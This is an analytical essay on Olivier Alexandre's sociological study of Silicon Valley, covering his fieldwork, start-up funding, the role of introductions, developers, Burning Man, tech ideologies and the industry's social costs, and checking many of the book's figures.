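# Olivier Alexandre's "La Tech. Quand la Silicon Valley refait le monde": method, argument, reception and treatment of AI

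## The book and the fieldwork behind it

*La Tech. Quand la Silicon Valley refait le monde* is a sociological study of Silicon Valley by Olivier Alexandre, a sociologist at the CNRS, the French national research centre. The Paris publisher Seuil released the 560-page book in March 2023, and University of California Press published a 344-page English edition, *Tech*, in 2025. Alexandre uses "La Tech", or "Tech", to mean both the industry centred on the Valley and the outlook of the people who work in it. He writes less about the famous founders than about the many people who seek investors, hire programmers and look for a product that works.

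Silicon Valley has no official borders. In a 2023 CNRS News interview, *Silicon Valley, a sociologist in the tech kingdom*, Alexandre counts three million people working directly or indirectly in tech, out of nine million inhabitants, and around 15,000 companies, half of them with fewer than ten employees. He also gives the area as 200 square kilometres, but this cannot be the territory where the nine million live, because it would be more than twice as densely populated as Paris. The population figure fits the wider San Francisco Bay Area better. Philippe Deubel's *Note de lecture : La tech*, a summary of the French edition for economics teachers, describes a region that runs from Santa Clara County in the south to San Francisco and includes Oakland and Berkeley.

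A start-up is a young company that has not yet settled how it will make money. *The myth of the entrepreneur*, a post on a blog about start-ups, gives a common definition of one as a temporary entity looking for a business model that it can repeat and scale up. Venture capital is money that investors put into such companies in exchange for shares, expecting a few large successes to cover the losses from many failures. Alexandre puts the ratio in the Valley at nine failures to one success. At those odds, an investor who puts $1 million into each of ten start-ups and loses all the money in nine needs the tenth to return more than $10 million to make a profit.

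### From Netflix to the whole Valley

Alexandre studied cinema before he studied Silicon Valley. He took his doctorate at the EHESS, a Paris graduate school for the social sciences, and La Vie des idées' author page *Olivier Alexandre* lists two books on French film culture, from 2015 and 2018. According to his December 2020 slides, *L'industrie du code*, he studied the French film industry between 2008 and 2012 by conducting more than 200 interviews, working through archives and sitting in on shoots, editing sessions, press screenings and the Cannes festival. He later used much the same method in California.

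Netflix's launch in France in 2014 alarmed the people Alexandre had been studying, so he decided to study the company during his postdoctoral years. His contact at Stanford University was Fred Turner, a professor of communication who wrote a well-known history of how the Californian counterculture influenced computing. Alexandre had interviewed Turner and brought him to Paris to speak. In his chapter of *Retour d'utopie* (2023), by Alexandre, Cazals and colleagues, he recalls proposing a stay of one or two months for fieldwork on Netflix. Turner's support got him a visiting scholar title and a much longer stay, which led to a different project.

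Alexandre never got approval from Netflix's press team to study the company from the inside. He explains in University of California Press' *Q&A with Olivier Alexandre, author of "Tech"* (2025) that getting approval takes several rounds of interviews and checks, and that nobody inside will talk without it. Some material was public: employees published technical articles in open access, and the company's culture memo was online. When Alexandre cycled to the campus in Los Gatos, he found no fences or walls, but he could not enter the buildings.

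He calls this the tech transparency paradox. In his essay *Tech* for the website Rorotoko, he writes that code, companies and people all seem open, but only to someone with something to bet, sell or buy. The stake can be money, programming skill, contacts, knowledge of a foreign market or even a shared taste for climbing. A sociologist from abroad had none of these to offer. In the French version of the CNRS interview, CNRS Le Journal's *Silicon Valley, un sociologue au royaume de la tech*, he describes the companies and their technologies as a "double black box". Access to the offices would have helped only with the companies. Ten years later, his slides for a December 2025 symposium, *On y voit (presque) rien* ("You can see (almost) nothing"), still listed the obstacles as "ignore", "PR" and "NDA", the non-disclosure agreements that bind employees to silence.

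After failing to get access to Netflix, Alexandre looked for a general sociology of the Valley, found none, and set out to write one. The gap he claims is fairly narrow. He grants that historians, geographers, lawyers, business scholars and journalists had covered the region at length, and academic work on it goes back decades. Hervé Lebret's 2023 post on the book, *Tech – When Silicon Valley Changes the World*, quotes AnnaLee Saxenian on her master's thesis from around 1979, which predicted that the region was about to stop growing. Alexandre could not find a study that treated the region's investors, programmers, companies and beliefs as a single system. He reports Turner's explanation that fieldwork was scarce because Stanford and Berkeley, the two big local universities, hired researchers who worked on national questions and did not study the industry next door.

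### What he collected

The 2020 slides give the fullest list of the evidence. Alexandre interviewed entrepreneurs, "techies" (developers, designers and data analysts), investors, lawyers, journalists, academics and civil servants. He went to trade events such as TechCrunch, Dreamforce and Semicon West, and to meet-ups, workshops, hackathons and contests where founders pitch their projects. He observed companies at every stage, from firms funded by their founders to the tech giants. He also used Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-ups and their funding, along with press coverage, LinkedIn profiles, trials and hearings, and talks and archives in law, business and computer science at Stanford. The court material is especially useful because a lawsuit can reveal what a press office would withhold.

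Alexandre's slides list the categories of interviewee but not the number in each, so the balance between investors and civil servants, for example, is unclear. He told CNRS News that he tried to match the demographics of the population and of its organisations. He also counted over 2,000 observations, or nearly three a day over two years on site, which suggests that a single observation was often as small as a pitch or a conversation.

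Alexandre's interview totals vary between accounts. The slides give 146 interviews for 2015 to 2020, and the introduction to the French edition gives 147. The CNRS interview of October 2023 has "nearly 150", and the 2025 essay for Rorotoko has more than 150. The simplest explanation is that he did one more interview after 2020 and later rounded the total. In the September 2025 interview with his American publisher, he repeated the figure of 2,000 observations and his 2023 remark about Yahoo's decline, so he seems unlikely to have done much new fieldwork for the English edition.

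The years can also be reconciled. *Jobs, Bezos, Musk et les autres*, a 2023 review by the anthropologist Marc Abélès, dates the study to 2015–2022, which matches the seven years that Alexandre mentioned to CNRS News, two of them in California. The "ten years" mentioned in the 2025 interviews run from his arrival to the English edition. (Alexandre also writes that he finished the book in 2025, just before Donald Trump's second election, but that election was in November 2024.) The timing affects everything the book offers on artificial intelligence. If 146 of the 147 interviews were complete by December 2020, practically all of the testimony predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

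### Getting in

Alexandre knew nobody when he arrived. He spent his days at a computer, gathering data and writing to strangers. Fewer than one in ten replied, and only half of those replies led to an interview. At that rate, under 5%, 147 interviews would have required more than 2,900 messages.

The number is large but plausible, at about four messages a day over two years. Still, cold messages were clearly not his only way to get interviews. He told CNRS News that the study went nowhere until he understood that people in the Valley meet through an introduction by someone both sides know. His compatriots were one source of such contacts. He found that French newcomers tend to avoid each other, to their disadvantage, because expatriate networks supply information and go-betweens. Turner was another source, and Alexandre went with him to the anniversary of the Trips Festival, a landmark of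 the 1960s counterculture, and to a Burning Man evening at the Battery, an exclusive San Francisco club. Alexandre also went to meet-ups and pitch contests between six and eight in the evening. He has not published how many interviews came by each route. If introductions supplied half of them, he would still have sent about 1,500 cold messages.

He also lived much like the people he was studying. He moved house several times in two years because of the rents, slept from midnight to half past six, and went through a newcomer's excitement and then discouragement. He could therefore see well what it is like to arrive in the Valley and try to get noticed, but he saw much less of people who had no need to be noticed, such as senior executives, and of decisions made privately within companies.

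### Four errors to avoid

In the 2025 interview with University of California Press, Alexandre names four mistakes that lie in wait for anyone studying Tech.

- The *mayfly syndrome* is the habit of flying at whatever shines at the moment, one founder or product after another, and missing what surrounds it. Yahoo was a giant when he began and a joke in the industry by the time he had finished.
- The *entrepreneurial myth* treats founders as heroes born with exceptional powers. Despising them is no better than worshipping them, in his view, since neither explains where their influence and resources come from.
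- *Techno-moralism* means judging technology as good or bad before describing it. He prefers to set out the values of people in the industry and to point out where their conduct departs from them.
- The *Disneyland effect* is the distraction of a place that stages conferences, demonstrations, parties and public quarrels almost daily. A visitor can enjoy the park and learn nothing about how it runs.

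He addressed the first and last of these by taking time. In the interview he calls the result a slow study of a fast-moving industry, and he argues that names and attractions changed over the years while the underlying organisation stayed the same. That claim is plausible for matters such as how investors choose companies, but riskier for political attitudes, which by his own account shifted sharply between 2015 and 2025. The rule against moralism also has limits. Abélès reports that the 2023 text ends with a call to regulate venture capital and politicise Tech, so Alexandre postpones judgement more than he gives it up.

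### What the design can support

Alexandre's two years in the Valley and some 147 long interviews are good evidence of how people there find work, money and each other, and of how they explain what they do. When a lawyer, a programmer and an investor independently describe the same rule of conduct, and the researcher has been caught out by it himself, the rule is probably real. Abélès thinks that being a foreigner, a "temporary migrant" in the book's phrase (p. 32), also gave Alexandre some distance from the fascination common in most writing on the region, but finds the analysis too attached to insiders' categories.

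The sample of 147 people cannot reliably show how common anything is. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and this one was not random. It leans towards people who answer strangers, people whom the French community and Turner's acquaintances could reach, and people who were still in Silicon Valley. The last bias may be the most serious, since most ventures there fail and many of those who fail go home. The larger counts in the book are a better source for proportions. Deubel cites one of 25,000 entrepreneurs identified in 2022, of whom 19% were women.

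The study's design is weakest on causes. Alexandre treats the Valley's success as an "enigma", but Abélès points out that he does not compare the Valley with other technology regions. Even if dense networks and tolerance of failure do characterize the Valley, showing that they produced its success rather than merely accompanied it would require a comparison with a region that had both and did not prosper, or one that prospered with neither. The book's account of what happens inside closed companies also depends on what employees were free and willing to tell, and Alexandre himself warns that people in the industry live by telling stories.

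### Three parts, two editions

The English edition has three parts of three chapters each. The chapter titles and starting page numbers below come from its contents list. The chapter subjects are based on what Deubel and Lebret report about the French edition, matched to the English chapters by order.

| Part | Chapter | Subject | Opens on page |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Introduction | the study and its interviews | 1 |
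| Space | 1. What Is Tech? | the region, its workers and its software | 25 |
| | 2. Surviving in an Investment Economy | start-ups and the investors who fund them | 50 |
| | 3. Making Culture a Universal Variable | local manners and the reception of newcomers | 78 |
| Work | 4. Geniuses at Work | entrepreneurs, as legend and as they are | 101 |
| | 5. Evolutionary Companies | firms under pressure to keep changing | 133 |
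| | 6. Programming Uncertainty | developers and how they organise their work | 159 |
| Spirit | 7. Burning Man, the Spirit of Silicon Valley | the yearly festival in the Nevada desert | 187 |
| | 8. Technology, a Religion of the Future | libertarian, transhumanist and longtermist ideas | 210 |
| | 9. The Wolf of Market Street | inequality, housing and protest against Tech | 234 |
| | Conclusion: Tech's Political Future | the case for regulation | 257 |

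As far as its reviewers describe it, the French edition follows the same plan as the English one. Deubel summarises it under the headings of space, work and spirit. Lebret places the developers in chapter 6, as in the English edition, followed by Burning Man (pp. 361–382), the Valley's ideologies (from p. 387) and the housing conflict in San Francisco (p. 438). Some of the material is older than either edition. The third chapter shares its title phrase with Alexandre's journal article *Culture as a Universal Variable* (2022), on how people in the Valley take in a constant stream of newcomers but select only a few to work with.

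It is harder to tell what changed between 2023 and 2025. The library record for Alexandre's *Tech* notes that the book first appeared as *La Tech* and mentions no revision. Judging by the page counts, any cuts probably fell mainly on the earlier chapters, those on the economy, work and the festival. The text up to the end of the Burning Man chapter takes up about 380 pages in French and 209 in English, a little over half as many. The two chapters after it take up between 52 and 72 pages in French and 47 in English. Slightly larger pages and the usual compactness of English explain part of the difference, but they should affect the whole book equally.

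Any new material is most likely in the conclusion. In the Rorotoko essay, Alexandre invites readers to compare the conclusion's tone with the introduction's, and he connects the difference to the many tech leaders who have come to support Trump, when very few did when he began. The French text already closed with an appeal to political and business leaders (p. 456), so a political ending was not new in 2025.

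## How the book says Silicon Valley works

Alexandre's main claim is that the organisation of Silicon Valley matters more than its famous founders and companies. "The star is the system," he writes in his essay *Tech*, and he counts data, people, infrastructure and capital among the system's parts. In his 2022 article on the Valley's culture, he also criticises the entrepreneurial myth. He argues that accounts of visionaries feature people already known to have succeeded and leave out those who failed, so nobody can tell whether the people who failed had the same gifts.

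Most of the region's companies are small. Of the 12,371 whose workforce Alexandre could find in Crunchbase, three quarters had 50 employees or fewer, and 105 had more than 10,000. About 35% had ten or fewer, well below the "half" he gave CNRS News. Even if all 2,197 companies of unknown size were that small, the share would rise only to 45%. His figure of three million tech workers must include a great many whose link to the industry is indirect. For 2025, he cites 3 million inhabitants and 300,000 direct tech jobs from the Silicon Valley Index, a statistical report on the region, though the Index evidently covers a smaller area than the one with nine million people.

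### Players

Alexandre calls the people in this system players. In a passage that Lebret translates (p. 28), he writes that entrepreneurs, investors and engineers want to change the world, "that is to say to put it into play". A player, whether a founder, an investor or an engineer, wants to use new technology to change how the world is organised. The term does not refer to leisure or amusement.

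Alexandre prefers the word "player" and rejects "agent", "actant" and "actor", all common in French sociology. "Agent", Pierre Bourdieu's usual term, suggests a person whose upbringing and social position largely shape what they do. "Actant", which Bruno Latour used, covers machines and other objects as well as people. "Actor" is more neutral, but it implies no wish to change anything. People in the Valley already talk about new, big or global players, and the word also implies a stake that one can lose.

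Deubel explains that players compete to improve their "placement" in a space with geographical, social and technological dimensions. The centre of activity has moved north from Santa Clara County through Palo Alto to San Francisco, and in 2013 the investor Danny Rimer was already comparing the area near San Jose to a rust belt. A programmer who joins a small firm in San Francisco is therefore betting on a place, a set of contacts and a type of software, while a job at an established company is safer but offers less to gain.

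### Money without ordinary accounts

In his 2025 slides, Alexandre sums up normal capitalism as corporation, commodification, property and profits, and digital capitalism as commons, free services, open source and promises. In *Jobs, Bezos, Musk, and the Rest*, the English version of his review, Abélès quotes the book's remark that players celebrate networks, free access and "disinterested exchange" (p. 88). Alexandre knows that companies depart from these ideals. His 2020 slides set open innovation beside a capitalism of patents, lawsuits and copyright.

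In practice, the ideals make ordinary accounting work badly. Alexandre says this is because many services are partly free, people exchange things without selling them, and most ventures fail (p. 89).

What a free service earns doesn't show how much it is worth to its users. Alexandre compares online services to public goods, because many people can consume them together (p. 90). The comparison is loose, since economists normally reserve the term for goods that nobody can be excluded from, and a website can require a password. But his point about accounting still holds: a company can have millions of users and earn almost nothing from them. Conversations between companies are just as hard to account for, because they have value but nobody is billed for them. One interviewee, used to secrecy in Paris and New York, was surprised to hear people he took for competitors discussing their business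 openly (p. 156).

Failure is the largest problem. Alexandre says that nine start-ups fail for every one that succeeds, and he applies the same ratio to projects inside large companies. In the 2022 article he reports that between 50% and 92% of companies go out of business within five years, depending on the source. Nine in ten is near the high end of that range, unless failure is defined more strictly, as investors define it. They count only a sale or a stock-market listing as success (p. 335), so a company can survive for years and still not count as one.

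Start-ups raise money in rounds, beginning with a small "seed" investment and continuing through Series A, B and C. Alexandre's counts of funding deals show how quickly the number of start-ups falls from one round to the next. The table combines these counts, which cover 2011 to 2021 and come from Crunchbase, with the company sizes he associates with each round.

| Round | Typical workforce | Deals, 2011–2021 | Deals per 100 seed deals |
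|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | usually no employees | 9,691 | 100 |
| Series A | a few dozen | 4,038 | 42 |
| Series B | 50 to 100 | 2,284 | 24 |
| Series C | 100 to 500 | 1,281 | 13 |

The figures count deals and do not track a fixed group of companies from one round to the next. Some firms that raised seed money in 2021 have since raised later rounds, and another 3,674 deals are not assigned to any round. The real drop is probably less steep, but it would still be large.

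These odds are harder on founders than on investors. If each company has one chance in ten, and the outcomes are independent, an investor with 30 companies has a 96% chance of at least one success, while a founder who tries three times has a 27% chance. The Valley needs people to accept those odds, and according to Alexandre they do so because they treat failure as a way of learning. One interviewee had left a doctoral programme at MIT with his co-founders and $2–3 million of investors' money. After several months they concluded that they had different ideas of what a company was for, and the team broke up. When he started again, he recalls, the investors told him, "OK you burned everything, but here is the money" (p. 96).

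Storytelling matters so much in Alexandre's account because investors who fund people on these terms cannot rely on past results or profits. A founder has to describe a company that does not yet exist, and investors have to decide whether they believe the description. Alexandre told CNRS News that telling stories gives people some control over their image in a very uncertain business but also exposes them to judgement. One interviewee says that founders who cannot explain what they are doing in one concise paragraph are going to fail (p. 272).

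The money also depends on the less visible work of lawyers, banks and recruitment firms. Another interviewee considers them decisive, and compares the Valley to Hollywood because both have such specialists, who can value, buy or liquidate a company (p. 70). The best lawyers in the region charge $600 an hour, according to Alexandre's 2025 slides. If the interviewee is right, a city that copies the Valley's investment funds and universities will also need these specialists.

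### Introductions and weak ties

Investors receive far more proposals than they have time to read. Around 2000, the most sought-after venture capitalists received about 200 requests a month, and by the mid-2010s they were receiving about 100 a day. Reading 100 proposals for ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours. Alexandre calls the increase in requests four- or five-fold, but his figures imply at least a tenfold increase, even if requests arrived only on working days.

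People deal with this overload through personal introductions. Suppose that A is a founder, C is an investor, and B knows them both. C would probably not answer a message from A, so A asks B for an introduction. If B puts them in touch and vouches for A, A owes B a favour. C has only given up some time and owes nothing at first, but may come to owe B as well if A's company turns out to be a good investment. In the French interview with CNRS Le Journal, Alexandre uses the word *créance*, a lender's claim on a borrower.

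B also takes a risk, because C will presumably trust B less after a wasted meeting. That gives B a reason to refuse, and local etiquette allows it. Alexandre reproduces a 2016 guide by the blogger Romain Serman, who warns that nobody can compel an introduction and that it should benefit everyone involved. Serman also describes a custom of helping strangers without asking for anything in return. The two practices are compatible if people remember who helped them. But Alexandre finds it hard to meet people there without self-interest playing a part, even at leisure, because anyone may be an opportunity.

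The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1973 that people often find jobs through acquaintances. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, while acquaintances move in other circles. Deubel reports that Alexandre uses this idea of weak ties to explain why players collect contacts and spend less effort on lasting friendships. This makes sense given the turnover, since a third of the workers Alexandre interviewed had left the region within five years. But B's word helps only if C has a reason to trust it, so the introduction needs at least one relationship closer than an exchange of business cards.

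Diasporas supply many of those relationships. Alexandre cites 2025 figures showing that 66% of the region's technology workers were born abroad. Indian, Chinese and French newcomers can turn to organised networks, often run by compatriots who have already succeeded. The Facebook group for French Tech meet-ups had 1,900 members in 2020. These networks also teach newcomers how to behave. One French interviewee took four years to realise that he should not try to imitate Americans (pp. 208–210).

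Alexandre's most original argument about contact is that people in the Valley publish these rules of behaviour in blogs and talks, while insiders in most closed circles, from the court of Louis XIV to the Parisian literary world, keep theirs to themselves. The Valley's rules include arriving on time, answering emails the same day, keeping messages to five lines and asking for 30 minutes if you don't need an hour. Publishing them brings in more newcomers, and therefore more opportunities. Insiders then choose partners by watching who follows the rules.

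This explains how a place can be both welcoming and selective, but the test must be weak. Anyone can learn to be punctual from a blog post, so punctuality is weak evidence of whether a founder can build a company. It mostly screens out people who are careless or have not yet learned the local manners, and recent immigrants are more likely to be in the second group.

The interviews give conflicting evidence on whether the Valley rewards merit. One failed founder who arrived without contacts says people there still take the attitude "we do not know you, but we will give you a chance" (p. 211). Another says he had the idea for Facebook in 2000 but got no further than an investor's assistant (p. 210). His claim is impossible to check, and he attributes success to both luck and perseverance. Alexandre's view is closer to the second man's. He told CNRS News that the Valley presents itself as a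 meritocracy but works like an aristocracy, built around Stanford and a few thousand people.

The best illustration is an interviewee's story about finding Google (p. 195). He put the same question to about fifty people with Stanford doctorates who still worked in the university's engineering departments: "Who is the best with the best idea?" Almost all named the two men behind Google. He notes that Google's algorithm also works by counting recommendations. The method rewarded merit among the people it reached, but it was very unlikely to find somebody in San Jose whom none of the fifty had met.

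### Companies that keep changing

Alexandre names his Proteus syndrome after the Greek sea god who changed shape to escape capture. Valley companies change their tasks, offices, names and managers, and they hire and dismiss staff as they go. Their leaders see change as desirable and inevitable, so they distrust routine, even though routine makes large organisations efficient. They then have to stay effective while everything changes (p. 242). For example, a product manager told Alexandre about people who used to test websites by clicking through them, until the company automated the work and told them to learn to code.

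In the book's account of how a company develops (pp. 242–245, translated by Lebret), enthusiasts first experiment in close contact with users, before anybody knows what the product is for. Alexandre's examples include the Homebrew Computer Club of the 1970s and the student rooms where Facebook began. After several years, the product stabilizes and the number of users grows. The company then needs skilled staff, whom the Valley calls "talents", and enough money to pay them. If it succeeds, it enters a third phase with a proven technology and a clear market, but procedures multiply and innovation slows. People in the Valley call such firms "slow moving organizations" and look down on them, however powerful they are, because their employees learn less.

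An interviewee says company culture hardens in the same way. The founder embodies the company's values while he is there, but when he leaves they "become boxes in an evaluation grid" (p. 283).

Large companies try to recover by buying smaller ones, for their inventions or for their teams. The book gives these totals:

| Company | Acquisitions | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 236 | 20 years | 11.8 |
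| Facebook | 82 | 15 years | 5.5 |
| Microsoft | 225 | 45 years | 5.0 |
| Amazon | 88 | 25 years | 3.5 |
| Apple | 100 | 44 years | 2.3 |

The passage gives an average of one acquisition a week, but Google's total works out at about one a month, and the five companies together average only one every 13 days. Two of them, Microsoft and Amazon, have their headquarters in the Seattle area, not in the Valley. The totals support the claim that large technology firms regularly buy other companies, but they do not show that the purchases restore innovation. A firm may also buy a start-up to remove a future competitor.

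### Developers

An investor told Alexandre that software developers had become indispensable to the world economy, and called them "strange animals" and the new *ouvriers spécialisés*. The French term means semi-skilled workers on a factory line, though it sounds like "specialised workers". The comparison fits developers' central place in production but not their bargaining power, because a factory could replace a line worker in days, while software companies compete hard for good programmers.

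Alexandre explains how Silicon Valley works by contrasting two authors (pp. 316–318). The historian Alfred Chandler described how large American companies of the 19th century gained an advantage from managers who headed separate divisions and passed information and orders down. Frederick Brooks, in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on software projects, recommended small teams around a central figure whom he compared to a chief surgeon. He wanted teams to be small because, if everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, five people have ten working relationships to maintain and ten people have 45.

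Alexandre, who studied cinema before he studied the Valley, contrasts developers with film crews, which have a script, and orchestras, which have a score. Developers begin without knowing how long the work will take or exactly what they will end up with, and their diagrams and scenarios soon go out of date. A manager's job is therefore less to transmit orders than to keep the team and the project coherent. Alexandre calls this coordination horizontal, but that does not mean the team members are equal, just as in an operating theatre everybody else is there to help the surgeon.

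Developers have no single course of training, and no body controls entry to the profession. Deubel reports that many say they taught themselves to program as children or teenagers, or learned from a friend or relative. They are mostly young men from comfortable backgrounds, so having a computer at home and a relative who could help may have mattered as much as talent. Abélès notes that certified training still helps developers consolidate their position later, in a market where they constantly assess their own worth. He also takes from the book that the work involves a lot of trial and error, stress and abandoned projects.

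Because good developers are scarce, Alexandre treats designing a recruitment procedure as innovative work in its own right (p. 250). Keeping employees is even harder, because California does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. A company has to make them want to stay, and it can offer a mission, a chance to learn, a salary, bonuses, perks and stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Alexandre links retention closely to a company's financial means (p. 259), which gives the giants an advantage over start-ups.

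Developers who leave the tech giants to found companies give up a high salary, health insurance, free meals, parental leave and help with childcare, and they work longer hours for a small chance of success. Alexandre concludes that the decision does not meet the criteria of rational choice, even though the profession prides itself on logic (p. 335). Developers cite the Valley's entrepreneurial culture and a wish to control the value their work creates. Founding a company could make them richer than any other path, though it is not the surest way to get rich.

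Founding a company is a defensible choice for somebody who can afford to lose money and easily find another job, but a poor one for somebody who needs a steady income. In the 2022 article, Alexandre puts a first job programming in C++ at about $110,000 a year and a founder's average income at about $50,000. By a rough calculation, the founder gives up $300,000 over five years, before counting benefits. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the founder would need a stake worth $3 million in the good case to break even on average. That is not a lot by the standards of a successful start-up. Founders who fail can also find other work. When the team from MIT broke up, one of the co-founders went to Google.

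### Who the founders are

Among the 25,000 entrepreneurs in the count that Deubel cites, the average age was about 45, 81% were men and 56% were US nationals. The largest foreign groups came from India, Israel and Canada. The popular image of a founder is a man in his twenties who dropped out of an American university, and only the "man" fits these figures well. Immigrants can become citizens, so the share of US nationals is compatible with the larger share of immigrants among tech workers. The fact that 60% of founders had started more than one company helps explain their average age (pp. 170–172).

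The total number of founders is uncertain. Alexandre's 2025 slides give a figure of more than 30,000 entrepreneurs, and he told CNRS News there were about 35,000 company heads. The 25,000 are probably only those he could identify, so the percentages based on them are more useful than the count itself.

In the 2025 slides, Alexandre separates out "superentrepreneurs", who make up 4% of the total, or about 1,000 people. He writes that women succeed less often and adds the figure 5.3%. This must be women's share of the superentrepreneurs, because a 5.3% success rate would be higher than the 4% average. On that reading, about 1.1% of the women and 4.7% of the men reached the top group, which means that women founders were roughly a quarter as likely as men to get there.

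Young founders are a minority overall, but according to the slides, 95% of the most successful are under 35. That figure is surprisingly high, and Alexandre does not specify whether he counts age when the company was founded or when it succeeded. He made a similar point to CNRS News, however, saying that the image of the graduate in his twenties fairly describes the founders of companies that reach the stock market, which are a tiny minority. Even among superentrepreneurs, only about 4% are dropouts. Three quarters of the entrepreneurs in the slides have a degree from an American university, most often Stanford, Berkeley, Harvard or MIT, and children of highly educated professionals are over-represented among them.

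## What the book says about beliefs, social costs and AI

In the last third of the book, Alexandre turns to the beliefs that keep people committed to work that usually fails. He begins with Burning Man, an annual festival in Nevada's Black Rock Desert. Lebret wondered at first why a book about an industry gave a festival so much space, but he later advised his readers to study the chapter carefully.

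### Burning Man

The festival began in 1986 as a picnic for about twenty people on a San Francisco beach. Deubel puts attendance at 70,000 thirty years later, and Abélès gives nearly 80,000 for 2022. Participants spend about a week in a temporary city. Alexandre told CNRS News that the temperature there falls below zero at night and passes 40 °C by day. At the end of the festival, participants burn the Man, a huge wooden structure in the middle of the camp.

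For the rest of the year, many of these people produce digital tools, measuring instruments and methods of calculation. Alexandre argues that this work disenchants the world and that the festival enchants it again (p. 382). The term comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who called the modern world disenchanted because people believe they can master everything by calculation. Business still continues during the week. According to Deubel, people in the convoys to and from the desert talk about raising funds, poaching staff and buying companies.

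Alexandre also sees the festival as training. He draws on the idea of habitus, the lasting habits of judgement and taste that people acquire from their upbringing and early experiences. Life in the desert depends on improvising with strangers, and Alexandre describes it as a series of tests that bring these habits "into play", including the way people present themselves (pp. 361–362). A player in the Valley tries to put the world into play, and at Burning Man he also puts himself into play. Participants use what they have learned in their projects during the year, and they come away with an "ethos oriented towards change" (p. 382), which would suit companies that constantly reorganise.

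The festival also connects people. Participants talk about connecting with each other, with themselves and with earlier stages of their lives, and some take MDMA or LSD to feel the connection better. Alexandre links this to how unstable relationships are in the Valley, where people may leave almost overnight, expatriates rarely see their families, and the divorce rate has been among the highest in the country since the 1980s. For some participants, the festival is a substitute family. In 2008, 67% of participants were in touch with other "Burners" outside the event (p. 380).

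There is better evidence that the festival connects people than that it makes them more willing to change. The 67% figure covers participants from everywhere, but it shows that the contacts outlast the week. An effect on willingness to change is harder to show, because people who already enjoy upheaval are more likely to go. The festival also reaches few tech workers. Alexandre told CNRS News that a quarter of participants come from Silicon Valley. That is about 20,000 people a year, or less than 1% of the three million tech workers he counts.

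Any influence on the industry must therefore depend on who attends, and Alexandre says that big companies such as Google and Facebook are especially well represented. Deubel adds that in 2019 Google became the majority shareholder of the Burning Man Project, the charity behind the festival. This cannot be literally true, because a charity of this kind has no shareholders.

### A religion of the future

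In his 2025 essay *Tech*, Alexandre writes that success in the Valley means making things work. Most people apply this to code, products and companies, but some extend it to the body, society and government. They measure whatever they deal with and continuously try to improve it, "even if the system is not really a system". This habit helps explain the ideologies in his chapter on technology as a religion of the future.

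According to Deubel, people in the industry often present technology as humanity's path to salvation. Deubel names the three currents of thought that observers most often attribute to tech billionaires. Libertarians treat individual freedom of action and expression as sacred and want to extend market logic to every part of social life. Transhumanists believe that technology can and should fundamentally improve the human condition, including the body and mind. Longtermists believe that protecting humanity's very long-term future should be a leading priority now. They use quantitative analysis to try to identify the main problems ahead, and they look to philanthropists to fund the work.

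Alexandre describes longtermism more narrowly than longtermist philosophers usually do. He told CNRS News that longtermists want to work out "how to save and optimise potential future innovations". The philosophers usually start from the number of people who may live in the future and how good their lives could be, and many consider new technology, including AI, one of the greatest dangers to those people. Alexandre's description makes longtermism sound like another form of enthusiasm for technology and leaves out longtermists' disagreement with people who want to build faster. He draws finer distinctions in his December 2025 slides, which place 21 currents on a timeline starting in the 1940s, with separate entries for effective altruism, the movement from which longtermism grew, and for accelerationists, who want technological progress to speed up.

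These ideas spread through online publications and through discussion groups that bring together business people, academics and foundations. Abélès also mentions the many institutes and think tanks that have appeared at Harvard, Berkeley and Stanford. Money also helps spread the ideas, since investors and entrepreneurs such as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk have acquired the standing of intellectuals. Alexandre shows how the currents relate using a diagram that the writer Julia Galef published on her blog in 2013. Philosophers coined the word "longtermism" a few years later, so the diagram can show only the forerunners of that current.

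Alexandre describes the ideologies as mixtures of anarchism, liberalism and isolationism (p. 387). He finds in them a lack of empathy and a wish to go beyond the limits of mind and body (p. 388). But he questions how new or coherent they are, and how well they describe the region (p. 394). Most people there are pragmatic progressives, libertarians who are in favour of government, and liberals who mostly vote Democrat. Like Musk, they want the state to invest in technology and also to cut taxes. In a note that Lebret cites, Alexandre adds that the Libertarian Party had 2,600 registered voters out of 468,000 in San Francisco in the early 2010s, or about 0.6%. Many people with libertarian views surely register with another party or none, but these figures make it hard to call the city libertarian.

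A minority's ideology could still matter a great deal in Silicon Valley, where a few thousand people hold the leading roles. If some of them are transhumanists, they can fund transhumanist projects whatever their employees think. This would reconcile the chapter's attention to radical ideas with its caution about how many people hold them, but Alexandre would need to trace particular investments to particular beliefs to establish it. Abélès wanted a closer examination of the whole subject.

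### Costs and protests

Alexandre finds that the industry does some of its harm in its own region. According to Deubel, the median income of the richest tenth of the region's households rose by 87%, or $250,000, between 2010 and 2020, while a third of all households lived below the poverty line. The $250,000 must be the increase, because a final income of $250,000 would mean a starting income of only about $134,000, too low for the top tenth of such a rich region. The poverty figure is much higher than the official American measure would give. The line used is probably the income a household needs to cover basic costs without help, which is high where rents are so high.

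The work is often insecure. Receptionists, guards, cleaners and canteen staff live in precarious conditions. In his 2025 slides, Alexandre counts more than 39,000 contractors, temporary staff and other outside workers at technology companies in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties. Companies dismiss employees abruptly and subcontract work to firms in poorer countries where wages are low and the law gives workers little protection.

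The environmental costs include polluted soil and groundwater, campuses that make staff dependent on cars, and the mining of rare-earth metals. Alexandre told CNRS News that the industry claims to serve society but sits at the head of a production chain "built on unequal exchange". High rents come from concentrating well-paid jobs in one region, so moving jobs out of San Francisco would help with them. It would not reduce the mining and cheap assembly, which come with making electronics anywhere.

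Protesters in San Francisco have concentrated on housing. Alexandre's sources include interviews with activists, hearings at City Hall and protest actions. The housing activist Brian Basinger told him in July 2016 that he did not necessarily blame tech workers, who want to do good as they see it, but considered them a small part of a "sinister" system. He compared their absorption in a project to the psychology of war, in which people become "myopic to what surrounds them" (p. 438). He thought tech workers did not oppose a right to housing but felt unable to think about it. His organisation takes no money from companies or wealthy family foundations, because he has seen how money corrupts.

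Alexandre similarly said in his September 2025 interview with University of California Press that most people in the Valley ignore the scarcity of natural resources because they have no time to pay attention to it. When the public complains, the industry funds philanthropic programmes that technologists design and run. That would explain why Basinger refuses to take such money.

Lack of time is a good explanation for a programmer who works twelve hours a day, but a poor one for the companies. Alexandre also says that they lobby aggressively, and to do that they must have found time to think about public policy and decide what they want.

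### The case for controlling venture capital

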